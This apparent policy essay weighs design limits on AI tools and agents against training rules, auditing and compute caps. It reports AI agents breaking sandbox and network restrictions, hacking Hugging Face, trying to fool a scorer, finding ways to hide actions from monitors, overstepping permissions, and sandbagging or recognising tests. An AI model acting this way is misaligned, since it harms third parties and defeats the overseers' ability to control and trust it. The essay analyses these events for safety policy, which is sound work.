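A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 51 per cent is not evidence of a strong preference for misbehaviour. The documents about misbehaving AI also made no difference in scenarios they did not cover. Removing discussion of AI and adding good examples had clearer effects, which extended to those scenarios too.

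All four versions then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the version trained on stories of misbehaving AI did better after fine-tuning than the one trained on ordinary text.

These results are about imitation. Tice and colleagues describe their test as measuring how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave, and a model can choose between two written answers without having a lasting aim. The results do show that developers can change this behaviour by choosing different training text. A more direct test of Langosco's claim would give a base model pairs of questions that differed only in whether anyone would act on the answer. If its forecasts shifted in a consistent direction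 when people would act on them, that would be evidence of steering.

Even strong evidence that pretraining is safe would not show that later training is safe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers whether a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback is still a predictor, one that now predicts what a very helpful person would write. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain. The model no longer has to predict every kind of author, so training might discard most of its representation of the helpful person and keep only the planning. They suggest mixing pretraining data into the later training, or penalising the model for moving too far from its original predictions.

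Later training can make a model's predictions less accurate. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after fine-tuning, though it does not treat this as proof of goal-seeking. But reinforcement learning made Turtel and colleagues' forecaster better calibrated, because it rewarded accuracy. A rule that treated all reinforcement learning alike would not account for this difference.

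## Can a limit on tools and autonomy contain a goal acquired in training?

Even if training has given the model inside the forecasting tool an unwanted goal, the tool can affect the world only through people who read its answers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early defence of such limits. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes it at length and then argues against it. Karnofsky divides a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would best serve some aim, then either displays that action, as a tool does, or carries it out, as an agent does. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to a driver, who can ignore it. Karnofsky expected that programmers could keep even a very capable system as a tool, because they can nearly always separate the two steps.

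He also thought that a tool would have no reason to trick its user. An unwanted goal undermines that claim because it could distort the tool's calculation. The separation would still prevent the tool from carrying anything out. But a model may act before there is a product to restrict, its answers alone may do enough damage, or somebody may later reconnect it to tools.

### Before there is a product

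In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI had begun training it and several others with reinforcement learning in May and June. Many of the training tasks barred internet access and communication between agents, but the agents got around both restrictions. One left a note for others on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May.

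OpenAI rebuilt the affected internal service in early July and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The rebuild erased the agents' improvised message board, but they had a new one by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and were still working their way into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, when an alert led the company to investigate.

The test required agents to break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when they studied about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the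 automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. The agents had already found a way to get the codes by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject codes obtained that way. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents persisted for days and adapted to obstacles, which is goal-directed behaviour in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. How much of the goal came from training is less clear. The prompt set the task, and the agents' willingness to cheat may have come from earlier training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced them. Only OpenAI vouches for this finding. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the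 company asked the outside reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The reviewers took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

The transcripts don't fit a single concealed plan very well. Some agents read the board and refused to take part on ethical grounds, and Greenblatt says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to fool the scorer.

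A smaller incident followed on 20 September, during a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes it, based on OpenAI's report. An agent had to find information about a blog post's author using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed which public test the task came from and looked for the answer there. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI manually stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

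OpenAI said that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". Correct feedback had therefore not prevented it, as in the experiments on goal misgeneralization. However, OpenAI decided not to finish training that model, and further penalties might have removed the behaviour.

A rule on finished products would not have applied in either case, so the incidents show a gap in such rules. They are not evidence that a tool or a predictor acquires goals, because OpenAI had trained these models as agents, to use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The forecasting tool would have had little opportunity for such behaviour if its developers had trained it only on supplied text, but the forecaster that Afifi and colleagues trained to search the web had more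 opportunity.

Restricting what a model can do is still useful, but the restriction has to begin during training. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts this as the company's second halt in three months. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

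Such isolation is hard to achieve. Before the restart, OpenAI had kept a few connections to services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

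Defenders of design limits can also cite a result from the July investigation. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Changing what surrounds a model can therefore greatly change its behaviour, even if its parameters stay the same. However, the result does not isolate the effect of removing tools, and OpenAI devised the test after the attack, with that behaviour in mind. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when a developer runs many agents. If 600 of 1,200 agents would otherwise have misbehaved, about six still would, and in July one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others.

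### Harm through answers alone

A single false forecast could be disastrous if a large, urgent decision depended on it, such as whether to evacuate a city. Most serious harms would need the many coordinated errors that Bengio and colleagues describe. For example, if the health ministry keeps its extra wards closed because of one low forecast, patients will soon start to fill the corridors and officials will reconsider.

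Each additional distorted forecast gives reviewers another chance to notice. If they have an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each one, twenty distortions would all go unnoticed 12 per cent of the time, and fifty only 0.5 per cent. But Gwern argues that people check a tool's answers less as they use it more and come to trust it. If the chance of catching each distortion fell to 1 per cent, all fifty would go unnoticed about 60 per cent of the time.

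Memory would make it easier for the tool to distort its answers over time, since it could keep them consistent and learn which users acted on its advice. With more users, the same slant would reach more decisions, and each ministry might see too few forecasts to recognise a pattern, but ministries that pooled their records would find it sooner.

How easily people can check an answer also depends on its type. For example, people can easily verify the factors of a large number even when finding them is hard, but they have no similar way to check a forecast about the distant future.

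Free text gives a model more influence than a number does. An online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, suggests that a tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents it, so it would not select wording for its effect on the reader. A product that returns only a probability comes close to this, but a chatbot does not, because the same network produces the content and the wording together. It could recommend a plan and leave out the one drawback its user would have cared about.

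### New scaffolding for the same parameters

Karnofsky's separation can be reversed. A programmer who can make a system display an action instead of carrying it out can usually undo that change, and neither step alters the model's parameters or any goal they contain.

In an earlier illustration, a model with a 10 per cent chance of having a harmful goal posed a 5 per cent risk of disaster with tools and a 0.5 per cent risk without them. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that somebody later turns the question-answering product into an agent. The risk becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.4 per cent. This is still well below 5 per cent, but most of it, 1 percentage point, comes from the possible conversion.

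The chance of conversion depends largely on who holds the parameters. A company that keeps them on its own servers can refuse to connect them to anything else, though customers may still build software around the model's answers. If the company publishes them, anyone with a copy can add tools and memory. A developer can also quarantine a suspect model's parameters, as OpenAI did with its research model after the July attack. A rule that limited only product features would not require a quarantine.

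Gwern expects people to keep turning tools into agents, partly for economic reasons. As a program gets faster, the person who approves its decisions accounts for more of the delay. If human review takes half the time spent on each trading decision, a faster program can at most double the speed of trading. The person may also come to contribute little. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the human partner at first improved the program's play. By around 2007, in Gwern's account, games increasingly turned on human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

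Gwern's other argument is that learning to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool, so if it has enough data to learn when acting is useful, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool on any task, and better wherever actions help. His many examples of useful actions include choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs far fewer patients than a fixed-size trial. The forecasting tool might do better if it could request the latest count of hospital beds instead of relying on whatever the ministry supplied.

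This argument is convincing about gathering information, but it uses "action" for very different things. Choosing which words in a question to concentrate on happens inside the network, so a ban on tools would not affect it. Looking up a bed count requires a tool, but a read-only one is enough. Neither requires permission to order beds or move money. Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. Navigation apps only give directions, but so many drivers follow them that they change the traffic. That is a good reason to worry about the influence of answers, but it does not show that a forecaster needs wide powers to forecast well.

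A system that only answers questions might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner controls. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so for almost any goal the best plan might be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. One commenter objects that a passive tool told to do something finite and then stop would stop. The reply is that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and carrying out the plan could still create an agent.

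The forecasting tool cannot propose plans, but the ministry could ask it whether hospitals would be less likely to overflow if the tool controlled admissions directly. The accurate answer might well be yes. Officials could then act on that answer and give the tool control, without knowing whether training had also given it a harmful goal.

### Whether a product ban changes what developers train

Defenders have a good reply to much of this. If companies cannot sell agents, they have less reason to train them, so fewer models go through the training that seems most likely to produce lasting goals. A design limit would then reduce both the harm a goal could do and the chance that one forms. If, for example, leaving out training on agent tasks cut the chance of a harmful goal from 10 to 2 per cent, the risk from an answering product that nobody converted into an agent would fall from 0.5 to 0.1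 per cent. The reply is strongest for people who think, as Cohen and Hutter do, that training for prediction alone rarely leads to dangerous planning.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes design limits but also provides some support for them. It says that companies build agents because doing so makes business sense. An effective ban would remove much of that business, although developers might still have other reasons to train agents.

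One such reason is that developers use their own models, which a ban on selling agents would still allow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. In one case, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, then restored limited use.

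Companies also train agents for research. OpenAI, for example, trained the model behind most of the July attack with no plan to release it. Neither case shows how much agent training would continue under a ban. Internal trials and research models help companies develop later products, so some of this work would probably stop if those products were illegal. Training is also expensive, and companies that couldn't sell agents might do less of it. But a company that used agents to speed up its own research could still find them worth the cost.

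If Gwern is right that practice at searching and experimenting improves a model's answers, a company that sells only answers still has a reason to train an agent. It can remove the tools before sale, but the model will keep any goal the training produced along with the improvement. The defender's reply therefore works best if training a model to predict fixed data produces a nearly equally good answering system.

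A ban on sales alone could also make failures harder for customers and independent testers to find, because more of the agents would run inside the companies that built them. The public would then depend more on what developers chose to disclose. Extending the ban to internal use and training conditions would address this, but inspectors would then need access to a company's research systems as well as its products.

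## Which restrictions fit which beliefs about how goals arise

A government choosing between a ban on agents and a rule about training has to assume something about where dangerous goals come from. Most of the dispute is among four beliefs. The first is that goals come only from the instructions and scaffolding that people add, which is close to Karnofsky's view of tools. The second is that they come from outcome-based training, which fits Hubinger's greater worry about the stages after pretraining. The third is that they come from imitating text written by people who had goals. The fourth is that they develop in any sufficiently capable learner, as Langosco suspects of strong predictors and as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of AI in general.

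These beliefs are compatible, and many researchers hold more than one. The table shows what each would imply if it were the whole truth.

| Source of dangerous goals | Limits on products | Limits on outcome-based training | Limits on training data | Limits on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and scaffolding | Remove most of the danger | Mainly make agents less competent | Little effect | Reduce the harm an agent can do |
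| Outcome-based training | Contain goals and may discourage the training | Prevent goals | Little direct effect | Reduce harm and may prevent long-term goals |
| Imitation of human text | Contain goals but allow slanted answers | Little benefit, and could remove a remedy | Prevent goals | Reduce harm only |
| Any sufficiently capable learner | Contain goals while answers have little influence | Delay goals at best | Help only if they keep the model narrow | Prevent goals |

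One incident shows how the same behaviour can support different rows. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent if it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. If aims come only from instructions and scaffolding, the agent was pursuing the user's aim with the means its software gave it, so a ban on unapproved actions would have solved the problem. Someone who blames outcome-based training would reply that rewards for finished tasks had taught the model to use any route that worked, and that removing its tools would leave this disposition in place. Lu and Bengio find faults in both the model and the system around it.

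If goals come from outcome-based training, rules about text leave the rewards unchanged. Such rules might still do some good, since Tice and colleagues' models kept part of the benefit of good examples through later fine-tuning. A limit on capability could reduce harm and also give training less opportunity to create a lasting goal, because a model too weak to finish a month-long project earns no reward for planning a month ahead.

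The imitation row has the least obvious entries. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitated human drives could explain behaviour that does nothing for the user's task, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one agent justified continuing partly by saying that its peers were doing the same. It may have been imitating people, who make the same excuse, but OpenAI linked the agents' unauthorised communication to training that allowed them to cooperate. A ban on all outcome-based training would leave imitated drives in place and could remove a way of correcting them. Rewards for accuracy improved the calibration of Turtel and colleagues' forecaster, and might also correct a model that had picked up an official's habit of understating risks. Only extremely strict limits on capability could prevent imitation, because researchers detected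 character traits in OLMo-3 after a tiny fraction of its pretraining.

If any capable learner develops goals, a predictor will eventually develop them even without rewards for outcomes, so only a limit on capability works for long. Aguirre (2025) proposes something close to this in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building artificial general intelligence. He would prevent the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but allow powerful tools that lack that combination. Yudkowsky and Soares would have reason to doubt that such tools would really lack it. If autonomy can develop in training, a general and superhumanly intelligent tool may become autonomous even if its designers left autonomy out.

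### A simple model of the risk

A rough formula shows how much these beliefs matter. The total risk is roughly *d* + *g* × *a*, where *d* is the risk from agency that designers put in deliberately, *g* is the chance that training leaves a dangerous goal, and *a* is the chance that such a goal causes a disaster through the channels the rules permit. The sum slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts cases where both kinds of disaster happen.

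A product ban reduces *d* directly. It may also reduce *a* by removing tools, and *g* by giving companies less reason to train agents. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Belief | *d*, *g*, *a* without a ban | Risk | *d*, *g*, *a* with a ban | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency mostly comes from design | 2%, 1%, 20% | 2.2% | 0.2%, 1%, 2% | 0.22% |
| Outcome-based training often creates goals | 2%, 20%, 50% | 12% | 0.2%, 15%, 20% | 3.2% |
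| Goals are common and answers are powerful | 2%, 50%, 80% | 42% | 0.2%, 50%, 72% | 36.2% |

If agency mostly comes from design, the ban removes 90 per cent of the risk and little else is needed. If outcome-based training often creates goals, the ban removes 73 per cent. That is a larger absolute reduction, almost 9 percentage points instead of 2, so the ban is well worth having. But it is insufficient, because the remaining risk is higher than the first row's risk before any ban. If the goals came from human text instead, the ban would probably leave *g* at 20 per cent, and the remaining risk would be 4.2 per cent.

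In the last row the ban is close to futile, removing only 14 per cent of the risk, because *a* falls only from 80 to 72 per cent, not because *g* is high. If confining the same model to answers cut *a* to 5 per cent, the total would drop to 2.7 per cent and the ban would remove 94 per cent of the risk. Someone who thinks half of all advanced models will have dangerous goals can therefore consistently support a ban on agents.

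The ban could also create false confidence. A ministry that buys a forecaster officially labelled "non-agentic" might check its answers less and use them for more decisions, which would raise *a*. In the first row, dangerous goals are so rare that no increase in *a* could make the compliant product more dangerous than the agents it replaced. In the middle row, *a* would have to rise from 20 to about 79 per cent. The danger from false confidence is greatest in the last row, where the ban does the least good and *a* would only have to reach 84 per cent, slightly above its level without the ban.

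In a less dramatic and more likely version, a government passes the ban and then drops a rule that would have worked equally well. Suppose that, in the middle row, restricting outcome-based training would cut *g* from 20 to 2 per cent. With that restriction alone, the risk would be 3 per cent, about the same as with the ban alone. With both, it would be 0.6 per cent, because the training restriction makes goals rarer and the ban makes them less harmful. Lu and Bengio make a similar case for combining Scientist AI with outside controls on permissions, tools and network access.

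### Whether a regulator could test for goals

If inspectors could determine whether a particular model had a dangerous goal, a government would not need to decide which belief was right. It could approve the safe models and reject the others.

An experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) gives some support to this idea. Researchers trained a model to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways its trainers did not intend. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it, and contrasts this with another 2025 experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in which access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

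Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and an AI investigator to examine them. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, then trained the model not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

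The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied raw texts outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that did not. One of them made models report faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

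The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22 per cent of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. For this second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 points. A regulator would not know which group a commercial model resembled.

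Some behaviours are also harder to find than others. Some models were trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did so in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts with some of the models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in clinical models after seeing ten answers in which the bias was present. It identified racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Altering the models' internal activity improved the results for race but worsened them for age.

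The success rates could overstate or understate how well real inspections would work. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge diffusely in training. But they used a small investigator model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do better.

Even so, a clean inspection might prove little at these detection rates. Suppose 20 per cent of models have a dangerous goal, and an inspection finds it 22 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among models that pass, the share with a dangerous goal is (0.2 × 0.78)/(0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8), or about 16 per cent. With a detection rate of 58 per cent, the share falls to 9.5 per cent. The better inspection roughly halves the risk from hidden goals but would not justify dropping the other rules.

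Inspecting the forecasting tool would be even harder if inspectors had only the finished product. The tool returns one number, so it cannot hold a conversation, continue a text or write the user's side of an exchange. Limiting its output this way makes it safer but also hides most of the evidence that auditors rely on, so inspectors would need access to the model inside it.

### Measures of goal-directedness

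An audit searches for a particular behaviour, but a regulator might prefer to score how goal-directed a system is and set a legal maximum. MacDermott and colleagues provide such a score, based on how well an assumed goal predicts a system's choices, but several of its limitations matter for regulation.

The inspector has to choose which outcomes to examine. A system that always gives the same answer to the same question scores the maximum for "producing exactly these answers", so scoring a language model on its own text reveals nothing about its goals. If the forecasting tool had a hidden goal of gaining customers, a test of its effect on hospital crowding could give a low score and miss that goal. A low score therefore does not show that a system has no goals, which is why MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen outcomes provide.

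One of their theorems makes the choice somewhat easier. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome. Suppose the tool could win customers over the next ten years only by influencing whether ministries cancel audits this year. An inspector could then look at the audits instead of waiting ten years. But the condition is strict, because the system must have no other way to affect the distant outcome.

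The score also cannot be calculated from past records alone. Inspectors have to try different behaviours in the system's environment and see what happens, which is easy when the environment is a grid with a mouse but impractical when it is a health ministry. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculation becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as officials and a forecaster would. They also doubt that looking inside a model avoids the problem. One method trains a classifier to recognise internal activity typical of goal-directed systems, but inspectors would still have to decide which of several similar goals the system had.

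Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something different, namely how fully a model uses its abilities on a task it has been given. Their score is:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong readings. If random choices produce a tower of 15 centimetres and the model's measuring skill would allow 17, a tower of 16 scores 0.5. The researchers estimated each model's skill by testing it on measuring alone. Models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the start of a larger task, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

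The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and several of the models dated from 2024. The agents that worked for days on the Hugging Face attack suggest that models have become more persistent since. The larger problem for a regulator is that the score covers only the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude goals that come from training. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from a low score whether a model was making little effort or pursuing a different goal.

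### Models that recognise tests

Testing has another weakness if a model can tell when someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

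This measures what models can do when asked directly. It does not show that they think about the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. Models also rated real conversations written by Claude as less test-like than those written by other companies' models, so the records differed in ways unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this.

Company reports suggest that models notice tests without being asked. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness of being tested but did not always say so. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed less sure that a scenario was real when the task concerned safety, but rarely challenged the user about it.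 An inspector who waited for a model to object would therefore often miss that it suspected a test.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other results barely changed. Anthropic offered the innocent explanation that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse in ordinary use too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because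 the model appeared to recognise the test.

A model that recognises tests may behave just as well in real use, but its good test results are weaker evidence that it will. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's internal activity reveals that it can distinguish tests from real use, even if it behaves well in both. A regulator could then identify which results to distrust, but would still not know how the model would use its ability to tell the two apart.

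Monitoring a product in real use avoids part of the problem, because there is no test for it to recognise. Lu and Bengio propose copying an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel to a separate monitor, which does not query the agent or change its inputs. For the forecasting tool, the monitor could store every forecast for comparison with what happened, but this would reveal a slant only after customers had received the forecasts.

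### Which rules a regulator could enforce

Without a reliable test for goals, a regulator has to enforce rules about things it can check. Scaffolding is the easiest to check, because an inspector can use a product and see whether it browses the web, remembers earlier questions or acts without approval. But developers and customers can easily change scaffolding later, so the regulator would need to inspect products repeatedly.

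Training rules are harder to enforce because inspectors cannot tell from a finished product how developers trained it. They would need the company's records and some assurance that those records were complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, describes several levels of assurance. At one of the lower levels, auditors examine samples and assume that the company is not deceiving them. A higher level requires full access to information, several accredited auditors and continuous monitoring over years. According to the paper, some of this work would probably require government involvement.

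Rules about training text are somewhat easier to check, because an inspector can sample the files. If 1 per cent of the documents broke a rule, a random sample of 500 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would still have to recognise the violation and be sure that the company had used these files and no others. Checking whether developers had correctly separated claims from facts throughout the text would take far more work.

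Computing power is comparatively easy to measure. Aguirre proposes that companies report how much they use to train and run models, and that governments set hard caps. Security features built into specialised chips could help enforce the caps, and only a handful of companies make those chips. But a cap is blunt, since it would treat a forecaster trained only on historical text the same as an agent trained with as much computing power. A developer could also stay below the cap while using the rewards that seem most likely to create goals. For someone who thinks that any capable learner develops goals, this bluntness matters little, because the cap is aimed at capability itself.

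An American bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines several of these approaches. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

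A capacity is easier to test than a goal, since an inspector can instruct a model to deceive someone and see how well it does, though a model could defeat this test by deliberately underperforming. The requirement to submit plans could matter more for goals that come from training, because officials could object to a training method before a company used it. Approval before public deployment would come too late for a model that caused harm during development, as OpenAI's did in July.

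Which rule is better can depend on how hard the rules are to enforce. In the invented example where outcome-based training often creates goals, the risk was 3 per cent under a training rule that everyone obeyed and 3.2 per cent under a product ban. If developers secretly broke the training rule for one model in ten, the average chance of a dangerous goal would rise from 2 to 3.8 per cent, and the total risk would rise to 3.9 per cent. The product ban would then be the better single rule, provided that companies obeyed it. If both rules were in force, the same violations of the training rule would raise the risk only from 0.6 to about 0.9 per cent, because the models with dangerous goals would still have no tools.
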